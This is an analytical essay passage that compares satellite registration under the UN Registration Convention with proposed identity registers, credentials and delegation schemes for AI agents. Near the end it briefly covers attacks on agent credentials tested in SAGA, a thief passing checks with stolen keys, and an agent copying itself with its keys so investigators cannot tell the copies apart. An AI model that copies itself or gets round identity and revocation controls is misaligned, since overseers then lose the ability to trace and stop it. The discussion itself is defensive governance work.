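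An international scheme already gives companies something like Estonia's personal code. Banks and regulators use the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code, to identify the parties to financial transactions. Each LEI has a public record that gives the entity's official name and address and, where available, its parent company. In 2014 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, established the non-profit Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the LEI.

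The verifiable legal entity identifier, or vLEI, is a digital credential based on this code. GLEIF approves issuers, and an issuer checks an organisation before giving it a credential. Further credentials can show that a person holds a role there, such as finance director. A travel company could extend this chain to its booking assistant by signing a statement of what the assistant may do. A hotel could then trace the assistant's authority back to the company.

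For agents that businesses operate, this would fill much of the gap left by Estonia's narrower plan, and it would work across borders. But a valid LEI is little evidence that a company can pay for the damage its agent does, so a company with hardly any assets could still present a valid credential. The scheme also wouldn't cover a private person running an agent at home. It identifies an organisation but doesn't settle whether that organisation or its software supplier should answer for a particular mistake.

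### Proposals for legal responsibility

A register of agents could copy a bargain from company law. Founders disclose certain facts and follow certain rules, and in return the law recognises the company and usually limits what its shareholders can lose. A deployer might get some legal protection in return for disclosing who is responsible for its agent and posting a bond that victims could claim against.

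That would give respectable companies a reason to register, which the Registration Convention hardly does for States. The difficulty is deciding how much protection to offer. If an agent causes a loss of €5 million and the bond covers €1 million, somebody has to bear the remaining €4 million. A low cap on the deployer's liability would leave it with the victim, who never agreed to the cap, but a high cap would give deployers little reason to register.

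*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a more detailed scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). The paper argues that today's technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. This "legal attribution gap" may also leave it unclear who owns something valuable that an agent produces.

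Under AULA, an agent's owner would register it as a legal object, closer to property than to a person, and the entry would tie it to one or more identified people or companies. The agent would also carry a "smart legal instrument", which resembles a contract with terms that a computer can apply. Software would check each action the agent attempts against those terms and the law in force at that moment. For the booking assistant, the terms might allow hotel reservations up to €500 but block any purchase that requires a loan. The responsible person could also withdraw the agent's authority, called a "legal kill switch" in the paper.

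AULA is much more demanding than a register, because it would control actions before they happen as well as help to assign blame afterwards. Legal terms such as "reasonable" are hard to turn into instructions for a computer, and a court could still find an action unlawful after a program had allowed it. The paper lists parties outside the framework among its limits, and the governance of the registry and testing in practice among its open questions. The kill switch works only where services respect the withdrawal or someone can reach the running software.

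The paper probably overstates the gap in the law itself. It cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also cites *Mobley v Workday*, in which a US court allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening tools had acted as an employer's agent. Neither outcome needed a register of AI systems. Evidence is often the larger problem, because a victim may not know which company's agent was involved or be able to see its records. The paper makes this point too, arguing that ordinary legal procedures are too slow to trace who is behind an agent that works across several organisations.

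### Whether registration should create responsibility

Under space law, a launching State is liable even if it never registers the satellite, so for liability the Register only helps victims find the right government. But registration does create a legal status for jurisdiction and control, which belong to the State that enters the satellite in its registry. This is why an incorrect or outdated entry matters so much after a sale.

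Liability for agents should depend on what the developer, deployer or user did, as it largely does now, whether or not the agent is registered. If liability came from registration, a deployer could avoid it by not registering, and the register would expose careful companies to lawsuits while scammers stayed off it.

The case for letting registration create more limited duties is stronger. The registered deployer could be required to receive complaints, keep the logs and stop the agent when a regulator lawfully orders it to. A court could also presume that the deployer was responsible unless the deployer showed otherwise. If the booking assistant made a thousand false reservations, the hotel could then claim against the travel company without finding out whether the fault lay in the model, the company's instructions or the traveller's request. The travel company could pass the cost on to the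 developer if the developer was to blame. This resembles the rule that lets a victim of space debris claim in full from any launching State, but it is easier on the deployer, which can rebut the presumption.

When an agent is transferred, the old deployer should keep its duties until the new one accepts them in the register, much as some governments require a letter from a satellite's buyer. The old deployer should also remain answerable for what the agent did before the transfer. If a deployer could end its duties just by announcing a sale, it could pass a troublesome agent to a shell company. But permanent liability for every later use would be much harsher on a software developer than on a launching State, because other people can copy and alter the software thousands of times.

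## What an entry says and how it is kept current

Article IV of the Registration Convention lists the facts a State of registry must send to the UN about each object, which fit into one row of a table. The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2025) contains Russia's entry for Cosmos-2588, a satellite launched in May 2025.

| Required information | Meaning | Entry for Cosmos-2588 |
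|---|---|---|
| Launching State or States | Who took part in the launch | Russian Federation |
| Designator or registration number | A label for the object | 3803-2025-006 |
| Date and place of launch | | 23 May 2025, no place given |
| Nodal period | Time for one trip round the Earth | 86.72 minutes |
| Inclination | Tilt of the orbit from the equator | 69.00 degrees |
| Apogee | Greatest height above the Earth | 189.008 km |
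| Perigee | Least height above the Earth | 49.104 km |
| General function | What the object is for | "Assignments on behalf of the Ministry of Defence of the Russian Federation" |

This entry shows when Russia launched the satellite, that Russia has jurisdiction and control over it, and that it serves some military purpose. Anyone with a claim for damage would know which government to approach. The entry omits the launch site, although the convention requires it and the column heading includes it.

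The entry doesn't specify Cosmos-2588's assignments. Independent astronomers had reported that the satellite shared an orbital plane with USA 338, which experts think is a spy satellite. US Space Command later confirmed to Breaking Defense (2025) that the launch had put a Russian satellite into an orbit near an American government satellite. The convention doesn't require Russia to disclose any of this.

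The declared orbit is also impossible for a working satellite, because the air at a height of 49 km would bring it down on its first pass. SatNOGS's *COSMOS 2588*, a page in the database of a volunteer network of ground stations, listed the satellite as operational in November 2026. The page gives an inclination of 73 degrees and a period of 94 minutes, which puts the satellite about 470 km up. Russia's figures for height and period agree, so a typing error in one column is unlikely. They may describe the rocket's path before its last engine burn. A note under the UN's table states that the data appear as received. According to its 2023 study, UNOOSA checks submissions for technical problems before publishing them, but this orbit got through.

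### Vague functions and optional fields

Since the convention asks only for a "general function", States can be as vague as they like. Another United Nations document in the same series, covering Russia's launches of November 2024, gives the function of 35 of the 54 objects as "Technological applications". Most of the 35 have names beginning SITRO-AIS, and AIS is the usual abbreviation for the radio system that ships use to identify themselves, so the name is probably more informative than the stated function. The entry for a cargo craft in the same document mentions fuel, water, oxygen, air and food for the International Space Station, so Russia can evidently be specific when it has no reason to withhold detail.

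Other countries do much the same. In 1999 the United States described one satellite's function as practical applications of space technology, such as weather or communications (United Nations). States have used similar wording for military satellites, according to UNOOSA's study. Some governments regard such satellites as "deniable" and think they needn't register them, although the treaty makes no exception. A vague entry is better than none because it still names a responsible State, but it is almost useless for judging whether a satellite is a threat.

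The UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008), better known as resolution 62/101, was meant to make entries fuller and more uniform. It recommends standard units and time reference, the international designator that most trackers use, more detail on function, and links to official information. It also suggests reporting when a satellite stops working, re-enters the atmosphere or moves to a disposal orbit. If a satellite gets a new owner or operator, the State of registry could report who it is, the date of the change, and any change of position or function. The recommendations are voluntary, and the resolution states that it does not amend the convention.

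UNOOSA turned these recommendations into a model form with four parts. Part A covers the treaty's requirements, Part B the extra technical facts, and Part C changes of supervision. Part D is for other voluntary information, such as the owner or operator and the launch vehicle. In UNOOSA's study, more than two thirds of the participants that register satellites use the form, and nearly two thirds named the owner or operator in their latest submission.

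The operator's name can be optional because the treaty makes States answerable, and a State is supposed to know its own operators. A register of agents would have to include the name, since no State is answerable for the operator.

### How soon the entry arrives

The convention sets no deadline. States must send the information "as soon as practicable", and UNOOSA found that governments take this to mean anything from days to years. Some send each entry separately, and others send monthly, quarterly or annual batches. Governments that set a deadline for their own operators allow between 14 days and three months after launch.

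Some of the delay is hard to avoid. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues point out that when a rocket releases many small satellites at once, an operator may need weeks or months to identify its own. Some governments wait to register a satellite until it has left the space station that carried it. Operators can't speed this up by registering with the UN directly, because UNOOSA accepts registrations only from governments and certain international organisations.

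A few registrants have set stricter rules. ESA must notify the UN within a month of a launch or of a change in an object's status. Its project managers must supply the planned dates and orbit six months before launch, so most of the entry is ready in advance. In Russia, operators have five days after launch to submit the information, and the space agency, Roscosmos, then has seven days to register the object. China must send the information to the UN within sixty days of registering an object at home.

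Russia's deadlines apply to its national registry, and it notifies the UN later. Russia sent the details of Cosmos-2588 to the UN 42 days after launch, and UNOOSA entered them in the Register 17 days after that.

Publication can take much longer. The UN received the data on Russia's November 2024 launches in a note dated 20 December and entered them in the Register on 6 January 2025, but the document containing them is dated 10 September. UNOOSA has to check, edit and translate each submission first. At one point in 2025 it was still processing about 50 of the roughly 80 submissions in its *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2025). For large constellations, a UN working group has suggested that governments put the information on their own websites in the meantime.

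One government in UNOOSA's study enters a satellite in its national registry when it authorises the mission, before launch. Afterwards the operator only has to supply the actual orbit, and the UN gets the registration about two weeks later. This seems the best method in the study, and it would suit agents well because a deployer knows most of the relevant facts before putting an agent into service.

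### Why the declared orbit can't prevent a collision

Even a prompt and accurate entry wouldn't enable an operator to avoid a collision. The apogee, perigee and inclination describe an orbit's size, shape and tilt. The period adds almost nothing, because it follows from the two heights:

T = 2π√(a³/μ)

Here T is the period, a is the Earth's radius plus the average of the apogee and perigee heights, and μ, a measure of the strength of the Earth's gravity, is about 398,600 km³/s². For the heights Russia declared for Cosmos-2588, a is about 6,490 km and T is 86.7 minutes, which matches the declared period.

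To predict where a satellite will be, an analyst also needs to know which way the orbital plane faces, how the ellipse is oriented within that plane, and where the satellite was at a stated moment. The convention does not require any of these, so two satellites with identical entries could be on opposite sides of the Earth or about to collide. The tracking data on SatNOGS include the direction of the orbital plane, an allowance for drag, and a time stamp accurate to the second.

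Rounding alone would spoil a prediction of a satellite's position. Russia gave the orbital periods of its November 2024 satellites to the nearest tenth of a minute, so each figure could be wrong by up to three seconds. After a day, or about 15 orbits, the error could reach 45 seconds, during which a satellite in low orbit travels about 340 km. More decimal places would help only briefly, because drag and engine burns keep changing the orbit and States don't regularly update the figures. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues conclude that registration data are useful for identifying objects but not for managing traffic.

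### Failure, disposal and re-entry

After registration, the convention requires the State of registry to send further notice only when an object has left Earth orbit, "to the greatest extent feasible and as soon as practicable". By ESA's count, roughly a fifth of the satellites now in orbit are dead. Their entries look the same as those of working satellites unless the State chooses to report that they have stopped working.

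Fewer than a third of the convention's parties in UNOOSA's study said they send re-entry notices or will do so. This probably overstates the neglect, since some of the others have never had a satellite re-enter. Russia does send notices. For May 2025 it listed 15 objects that had burned up, including 12 small satellites with 2024 designators and part of Cosmos-482, which dated from 1972. But Russia identifies these objects by their international designators and its new satellites by its own registration numbers, so a reader has to use the satellite's name to match a re-entry notice to its registration.

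China's sixty-day rule for amending the national entry after a break-up also applies when a satellite fails, changes orbit substantially or re-enters. But China doesn't pass information about failures and re-entries on to the UN, according to Masson-Zwaan and colleagues. By June 2024, 90 of the 733 objects it had registered were no longer in orbit. This information may well be in the national registry, but someone who consults only the international Register won't find it.

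Disposal needs a separate notice because a retired satellite may stay in space for centuries. Operators of satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, usually move retired ones several hundred kilometres higher to make room. The model form has fields for the date of the move and the satellite's condition afterwards, including whether the operator has passivated it, meaning drained the fuel and batteries that might make it explode. UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025) encourages governments to report disposals and re-entries, and to keep a contact for each operator.

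Updates can be hard to follow even when a State sends them. The UN publishes some as addenda to earlier documents, so a reader has to find both. UNOOSA's Online Index is meant to bring this material together and adds information from other sources, but in June 2026 it was unavailable because of changes to the website (UNOOSA).

### What an agent's entry might contain

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues link identifiers to the idea of an agent card, a structured description of the agent. They want people to find out where, why, how and by whom an agent is used. The card should describe the agent as deployed, because tests before release can't show how it will behave after a deployer or user retrains the model or connects it to new tools.

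The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a database of high-risk AI systems. Most are for uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The provider, usually the developer, must register the system before putting it on the market and keep the entry up to date. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems.

| Satellite entry | What an agent card would need | EU database |
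|---|---|---|
| Launching State | Deployer and developer, with a contact | Provider, with contact details |
| Designator | Identifier for the deployment and version | Trade name and any other reference |
| Date and place of launch | Date put into service, and host | Countries where the system is available |
| Orbital parameters | Model version, tools and permissions | Short account of its inputs and operating logic |
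| General function | Tasks, and the actions it may take | Intended purpose |
| Notice of re-entry | Active, suspended or retired | On the market, withdrawn or recalled |

The EU's entry identifies a product and its provider quite well, but it has no separate fields for the model version, tools or permissions. The instructions for use, which many providers must also upload, may cover some of this.

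The Act has no special category for agents, so whether an agent needs an entry depends on its intended use. The travel company's booking assistant would fall outside the listed uses. The agent Chan and colleagues describe, which screens CVs, conducts interviews and makes the final hiring decisions, would almost certainly be high-risk. The rules for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May the EU institutions agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 as part of the digital omnibus, a package of amendments. So in December 2026 even the provider of the hiring agent probably doesn't have to register it yet.

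China has begun with identity codes. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the country's market regulator released seven national standards for connecting AI agents on 26 June 2026. The standards, known together as GB/Z 185-2026, cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of capabilities, discovery of other agents, cooperation between agents, and tool use. They are voluntary guidance, and their aim is partly commercial, since companies could build agents more cheaply from standard components.

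According to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (蔡, 2026), a report from the state broadcaster CCTV, the scheme had issued over 2,000 codes to agents in key industries by late July. Each code is supposed to be unique and traceable. Covering identity and capabilities in separate standards is sensible, because an agent could then keep its code when its abilities change. But the number of codes issued doesn't show how many of the agents still run, or whether their descriptions are still correct. The CCTV report doesn't mention expiry or renewal.

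All of these schemes could repeat the problem of vague function descriptions, since "Customer support" would be about as informative as "Technological applications". A register could instead record whether the agent can spend money, contact strangers, change records or run code, and up to what limit. A bank or hotel could act on these details, and it would be easier to prove that one was false than that a general description was misleading.

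### Which facts go out of date first

Permissions probably change fastest. A traveller might let the booking assistant spend €500 on Monday, raise the limit to €2,000 on Tuesday and withdraw it on Wednesday. If each of the company's 10,000 users changed a permission once a month, one deployment would have more than 300 changes a day. Tools change the next fastest, since connecting an agent to a calendar or a payment account may take only a few minutes, and different users may connect different tools.

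Model versions usually last longer, perhaps weeks or months, but a change of model can alter the agent's behaviour for every user at once, and the deployer may not know about the change. The agent's purpose and the company responsible for it are likely to stay the same longest.

The register could therefore record the most that the deployer allows, such as payments of up to €2,000 with the user's approval, and leave each user's settings to the deployer's logs. Putting every current permission in a central register would be a mistake, because the entries would go out of date much as a declared orbit does. Fast-changing facts belong in the activity logs and real-time monitoring that Chan and colleagues propose as complements to identifiers. The deployer would have to update the register entry before raising the limit or adding a new kind of tool, and the developer would have to tell deployers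 when it changed the model.

Each field should also show the date someone last confirmed it. A reader could then see, for example, that the company's address was correct last week but that nobody had checked the model version since March. The UN's form has no such date for the orbital parameters, so readers can't tell how old they are.

### Expiry and abandoned agents

Entries in the UN Register don't expire. This suits satellites, because a dead satellite can still cause damage and the launching States remain liable for it. Permanent entries for agents would leave the register full of deployments that had ended without anyone reporting it. For example, a deployer that has gone out of business is unlikely to send a closing notice.

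If deployers had to renew their entries regularly, silence would count as a sign that something was wrong. The legal entity identifier for companies already works this way. The holder must renew its record every year, or the public record shows it as lapsed. Agents that can make payments might need renewal every 90 days, and agents that only read public information once a year. With a 90-day term, an abandoned agent would appear active for at most 90 days, and for about 45 days on average if deployers abandon agents at random times. With a yearly term, the average would be six months.

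Automatic renewal would defeat the purpose, because a script could keep renewing an entry long after the employee who wrote it had left. A named person should have to confirm that the deployer still uses the agent, that the main fields are correct and that someone can switch it off. This would be a small burden for a company with one or two deployments, but a company with thousands might be tempted to confirm them all without looking. Regulators could discourage that by checking a sample.

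An expired entry should stay in the register, because an investigator may need it months later, and expiry shouldn't release the deployer from responsibility. One missed email shouldn't shut down an agent that a hospital relies on, so the register could first mark the entry as unconfirmed and contact both the deployer and the host. If neither answered within, say, two weeks, the entry would lapse, and services could refuse the agent or have its credentials revoked.

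The software might keep running after its entry lapses. The host is most likely to notice, because it can see whether the account is still using computing power and who is paying for it. If the agent runs on a private machine, the lapsed entry would only serve as a warning to others not to deal with it.

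## Matching a satellite or an agent to its entry

A register entry helps an investigator or a shop only if they can match it to the satellite or agent they are dealing with. Most satellites don't transmit an identity that strangers can read. Kelso (2017) points out in *Challenges Identifying Newly Launched Objects* that the radar and telescope observations behind the American catalogue don't include a positive identification either. A sensor shows only that something was at a certain place and time. Analysts combine many such sightings into an orbit and compare it with the orbits they expect from recent launches.

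Matching a satellite to its entry was fairly easy when a rocket carried one large satellite, because analysts could usually tell the satellite from the spent stage by its size. It is much harder when one rocket releases dozens of small satellites.

### Finding one satellite in a swarm

The satellites in a swarm are often CubeSats, whose standard units are only ten centimetres across. According to NASA, several launches a year already carry more than 100 objects each. Launch companies release these objects into nearly the same orbit within a short time, and CubeSats look much alike from hundreds of kilometres away.

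The satellites may also drift apart slowly. If two leave the rocket at speeds that differ by one centimetre per second along the direction of travel, the gap between them grows by only about 2.6 km a day. Trackers may need days or weeks before they can follow each one reliably.

Someone then has to match each name to an orbit. For n names and n unidentified objects, there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible pairings. Ten objects give 3,628,800 pairings, and twenty give about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. These numbers overstate the practical difficulty, because each confirmed match removes a name and an orbit. In July 2017 a Proton rocket put 73 objects into orbit, including 55 satellites that found their own positions by GPS and sent them to the ground, according to *The First Orbital Flight of the ELROI Optical Satellite License Plate* (2019). Matching those 55 left 18 objects and cut the number of pairings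 from about 4 × 10¹⁰⁵ to 6 × 10¹⁵.

Many CubeSat operators have no such help. They have to hear from their satellite to identify it, but they may not hear from it until they know where to point the antenna. Skinner (2021) explains that CubeSats have weak radios, ground antennas have narrow beams, and each satellite passes overhead only briefly. A satellite's battery may run down or radiation may lock up its electronics before anyone finds it. About 27% of the CubeSats launched since 2000, excluding commercial constellations, were dead on arrival or failed soon afterwards. Until someone identifies a satellite, the launching State can't register it with the UN.

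In *On-orbit No-contact Anomaly Debug Procedure for the CuPID Cubesat* (2023), the CuPID team describes the search for its small satellite. Several sources supplied different possible orbits, and the antenna's beam could cover only one of them during each pass. After about a week the team knew which orbit was CuPID's, but the satellite still didn't respond to commands.

Results vary a lot, even within one launch. In December 2018 a Falcon 9 rocket released 64 satellites on a mission called SSO-A. Four months later 19 were still unidentified, according to Slashdot's *Over A Dozen Satellites From SpaceX's December Launch Can't Be Identified*, which summarises a report by The Verge. SpaceNews reported that some satellites were "unclaimed", but not necessarily dead, because their operators hadn't told the US Air Force which objects were theirs. But Svitak reports in *Identifying 2 S-band cubesats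 from a 64-satellite swarm within 5 hours* that the US Coast Guard picked out two CubeSats from a swarm of 64 in that time.

Skinner found that 10% to 20% of the objects from some launches may never be identified. In February 2026 the web page *Orbital elements of TRANSPORTER-14 OBJECT AE* still gave no owner or proper name for an object launched in June 2025.

When an operator or a volunteer has worked out a satellite's orbit independently, matching the satellite to its entry mostly means comparing that orbit with the tracked ones. Kelso tried a simple version of this on an Indian launch with 104 payloads, comparing the operators' orbits with the latest tracked ones. More recently, in *Transporter-17 Rideshare* (2026), an online discussion among satellite teams and radio volunteers, one participant had an orbit for a satellite listed as "Unknown 1" and calculated where it and the tracked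 objects would have been at the same moment, six days after launch. One tracked object was about 0.3 km away. Four others were within a kilometre in height and sideways position, but between 6 and 88 km ahead or behind. The comparison showed which catalogue number belonged to Unknown 1, but not whose satellite it was.

### Beacons and tags

Better planning at launch would prevent some of this confusion at little cost. The launch company can tell trackers the order of release and wait an orbit or two after releasing each pair of satellites. Skinner also recommends pushing the satellites out forwards and backwards along the orbit, which spreads them into a line. Satellites pushed upwards, downwards or sideways return to the same place after each orbit and bunch up again.

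Operators can also fit a device that trackers can read even when the satellite's main radio is silent. NASA describes several.

| Device | How trackers read it | Can it single out one satellite? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver with a separate radio | It sends its position and identity, often through a commercial satellite network | Yes | Takes the most space and power |
| Coded light | A telescope records its flashes | Yes | Needs a clear night and a roughly known orbit |
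| Radio tag | It answers a signal from the ground | Yes | Needs a very large ground antenna |
| Corner-cube reflectors | A laser shows how many the satellite carries | Only within a small group | Needs a precisely known orbit |
| Van Atta array | It sends a radar beam back to its source | No, identical arrays look the same | Needs special ground equipment |
| Bright paint or tape | It makes the satellite easier to see | No | Helps with tracking only |

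ELROI, a coded light developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is the closest thing to a licence plate. *Progress on ELROI satellite license plate flight prototypes* (2018) describes how it sends a 128-bit number by flashing for each 1 and staying dark for each 0. The design includes a small solar cell so the light could keep flashing after the satellite stopped working. This would be useful because operators switch off radio transmitters at the end of a mission, and trackers then have to keep watching a satellite to know which one it is. But the versions flown so far took their power from the host satellite. NASA reports that ELROI identified two CubeSats in 2024 and 2025.

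Anyone who recorded a fixed pattern of flashes could forge it by building a light that repeated it. This matters little for satellites, because a false one would also have to be in the right place at the right time. An AI agent has no orbit to check, and anyone can copy its name for free, so it needs a credential that others can check but can't copy.

### How an agent proves its identity

Most proposals rely on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The holder signs messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) propose a directory that uses these keys and is modelled on the system that turns website names into network addresses. A credential in such a directory would go through six steps.

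1. **Key generation.** The deployer creates the two keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. **Registration.** The deployer sends a registration authority the agent's details and a request for a certificate, which includes the public key. The authority checks the applicant and the details, either automatically or with a human reviewer.
3. **Issue.** A certificate authority signs a certificate that links the public key to the agent's name, and the directory stores it.
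4. **Presentation.** The agent shows the certificate to a service and signs something new, such as a random number the service has just chosen.
5. **Verification.** The service checks the signature, confirms that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, and makes sure that the certificate hasn't expired or been withdrawn.
6. **Revocation.** If someone steals the key, the certificate authority adds the certificate to a public list of withdrawn ones, or reports it as withdrawn when a service asks.

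The new signature in step 4 is essential because certificates are public and anyone can present a copy. Only someone with access to the private key can sign a newly generated number.

An agent's name in ANS gives its communication protocol, identifier, main capability, provider and version. One example in the paper is version 2.1 of a document translator from "AcmeCorp". People could claim desirable names they have no right to, as they have with web addresses. Huang and colleagues suggest that ANS may need a body like ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, to allocate names and settle disputes.

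Revocation also takes time to spread. ANS recommends that services keep a directory record for up to five minutes before checking it again. A service that relies on its saved copy could accept an agent for almost five minutes after the directory has removed it.

### Linking the agent to its user

A certificate can identify an agent without showing who sent it or what it may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) provides this information by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "log in with" buttons and one app's requests for access to another. The design uses three tokens, which are short, signed digital documents.

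The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues the user an ID token. The user then registers the agent with the same provider, or the company that supplies the agent does this automatically. The agent gets its own token, which can include its identifier, abilities and known limitations. Finally, the user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when that permission expires, and where a service can check whether it has been revoked. A service that trusts the identity provider can verify all three tokens.

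The user's signature is a weak point. Few shoppers manage their own signing keys, so the company supplying the agent might well keep the key for them. The signature would then show only that the company says the user agreed.

Writing the permissions is harder than signing them, because a user might forbid an agent to touch "sensitive data" and the agent might interpret that differently. South and colleagues therefore recommend precise rules about resources, such as which folders an agent can open, that ordinary software can enforce. An AI model could draft the rules from the user's instructions, and the user would approve them. This is sensible, though South and colleagues acknowledge that people stop reading approval requests when they receive too many.

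Listing an agent's limitations in its credential could also prevent mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can't process video, so it misses a specialist's recorded assessment and gives an incomplete recommendation. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to look at the recording.

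### What registration costs in practice

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested SAGA, a system that ties each agent to a registered user. A central service called the Provider keeps the register. Users prove that they are human, create keys for their agent, and sign a description of it that includes its device and network address. The Provider checks the signatures and adds its own.

Each user also decides which other agents may contact theirs. Before Ben's calendar agent can arrange a meeting with Anna's, it must ask the Provider for permission. If Anna's rules allow it, the Provider gives Ben's agent a single-use key that Anna created earlier. Ben's agent uses the key to get an access token from Anna's agent. With this token, the two agents can communicate without the Provider, but it works only for Ben's agent and for a limited time and number of requests.

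Registering an agent took the Provider about 213 milliseconds, and the user's side took another 15. On the three tasks tested, SAGA added 0.165 seconds, which was less than 0.6% of even the quickest task, an expense report that took about 28 seconds. The extra time depends mainly on how often an agent has to go back to the Provider:

extra time = (R + c) × ⌈m/Q⌉

Here m is the number of requests, Q is the number each token allows, and the brackets mean rounding up. R is the round-trip time for a message to the Provider, and c is the time spent on cryptography, about 7 milliseconds. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and R is 150 milliseconds. A new token for every request adds 15.7 seconds in total, while a new token for every ten requests adds about 1.6 seconds. Larger allowances save time but let a hijacked agent make more requests before its token runs out.

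These figures suggest that speed is no reason to avoid checking credentials. But if the travel company in the earlier example registered each of its 60,000 daily sessions and sub-agents, at 213 milliseconds each, the Provider would need about three and a half hours of computing a day. SAGA also would not allow this, since only a human user can register an agent.

Syros and colleagues also tested SAGA against eight attacks. It blocked seven, including attempts to use an expired token, a token issued to another agent, and another agent's registration details. In the eighth, a malicious agent with a valid token could communicate with its victim until the token expired or reached its limit. The researchers assumed that nobody had stolen a user's login and that the Provider followed the rules. The second assumption may be optimistic, because the Provider holds everyone's registrations.

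### Five registry designs

The quality of a credential depends on what someone checked before issuing it. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five designs, and the checks they require differ widely.

| Design | Who controls entry | What it verifies | How an entry or credential is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | A central registry, open to publishers with a GitHub account | Control of the account and, for some names, of a web domain | The registry changes the listing, and apps see this when they next check |
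| A2A agent cards | Whoever runs the agent's website | That the card came from that website | The website changes or removes the card |
| AGNTCY directory | The operators of many linked directories | Who signed a record, and that nobody has altered it | A new version gets a new digital fingerprint, but old copies may remain |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The organisation that uses the agent | The agent's account and the organisation's access rules | An administrator removes its access |
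| NANDA Index | Linked registries run by different bodies | Signed claims about the agent | The issuer marks a claim as revoked, or a short-lived claim expires |

The MCP Registry lists tools and data sources that agents can connect to, such as a program that searches a company's files, but not the agents themselves. It checks who published a tool but leaves it to the sites that host the code to check it. An A2A agent card is a description of an agent that the operator posts on their own website. Anyone with a website can create one, and unless the operator signs the card, it is only as trustworthy as the website.

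Entra is probably the most effective at revoking a company's own agents, because the same administrator controls both the list of agents and access to the company's systems. Agents built with some Microsoft tools appear on the list automatically. But the list is of little use to a shop with no connection to the company.

NANDA is better suited to dealings between strangers. Its claims often expire in less than five minutes, and Singh and colleagues say a revocation takes effect in under a second. They don't report testing that figure, and several of them are developing NANDA or AGNTCY. NANDA also requires services to agree on whose signed claims to trust, and reaching that agreement is harder than designing the format.

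The companies that created the open designs have since given up more control over them. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, took over A2A and AGNTCY in 2025, and that December Anthropic gave MCP to a new foundation under it. This makes a single company less likely to decide who gets listed, but it doesn't make the checks stricter.

### Signed web requests and government plans

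An agent browsing the web can prove that it holds a particular cryptographic key without appearing in any of these registries. Ordinary web requests include a line of text naming the software that sent them, but any program can copy that line. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, lets the sender use a key to sign chosen parts of each request.

A draft standard called Web Bot Auth applies this to bots and agents. The operator publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its website, and each request from its agents includes that address. The receiving site fetches the key and checks that the signature is valid and hasn't expired. OpenAI began signing requests from ChatGPT's agent in 2025, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can verify such signatures.

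This method is easy to adopt because it needs no central register. But a signature usually identifies only the company that operates the agent, not the user or the running copy. A fraudster can also buy a web domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly, so the shop still needs a way to judge an operator it has never heard of.

In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how to identify AI agents inside organisations, control what they may do and record their actions, using existing standards such as OAuth where possible. NIST also launched a wider initiative on standards for AI agents that month.

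US intelligence agencies have a similar problem. In August 2026 Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026). The article describes the idea as a digital "birth certificate" for people, devices and AI agents. The agencies had no such shared system and planned to start testing tools in the autumn. Cossa said security policy had aimed to give users as little access as possible, whereas an agent needs enough access to work independently. A birth certificate would solve only part of this problem, because it records an agent's origin but not its current permissions.

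### A shopping agent at a store

Suppose Anna asks her shopping agent to buy running shoes for up to €120 by six o'clock. The agent finds a pair at an online store and presents its certificate, a fresh signature and the tokens that South and colleagues describe.

| What the store checks | What it learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate and fresh signature | The request came from someone able to use the agent's key | Which software is using the key |
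| Anna's ID token | An identity provider logged her in | Her legal name, unless the provider checked and shared it |
| Delegation token | The agent may spend up to €120 on shoes until six | Whether she would like this pair |
| Revocation status | Nobody had cancelled the credentials at the last update | Whether a thief has a key that nobody has missed |

The store needs payment and a delivery address to make the sale, but it doesn't need Anna's name. South and colleagues suggest credentials that reveal only selected facts, such as that she is an adult. Such credentials would also limit what the identity provider learns, since a provider that verifies every purchase could build a record of where she shops.

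A thief who steals the agent's private key and tokens can pass every check, because the thief can sign just as the agent would. Stealing only the certificate would be useless, as would stealing only an access token in a system like SAGA, which ties each token to a key.

The €120 limit may not cap the total loss either. Ten stores could each accept a €120 order, for a total of €1,200, because none of them sees the others' sales. Only someone who sees all the payments, such as the card company, can enforce an overall limit. If Anna reports the theft at two and the stores update their revocation lists every hour, some could go on accepting orders until three. Including her delivery address in the signed delegation would help, because the thief couldn't have the shoes sent elsewhere without invalidating the signature.

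The software can also change while the key stays the same. The deployer might replace the agent's model with a cheaper one that makes more mistakes, or an attacker might take over the computer and make it sign requests without copying the key. The store would receive the same valid identity in either case. If an agent copies itself along with its keys, SAGA treats the copy as the original, so the copy has the same permissions and an investigator might not be able to tell them apart.

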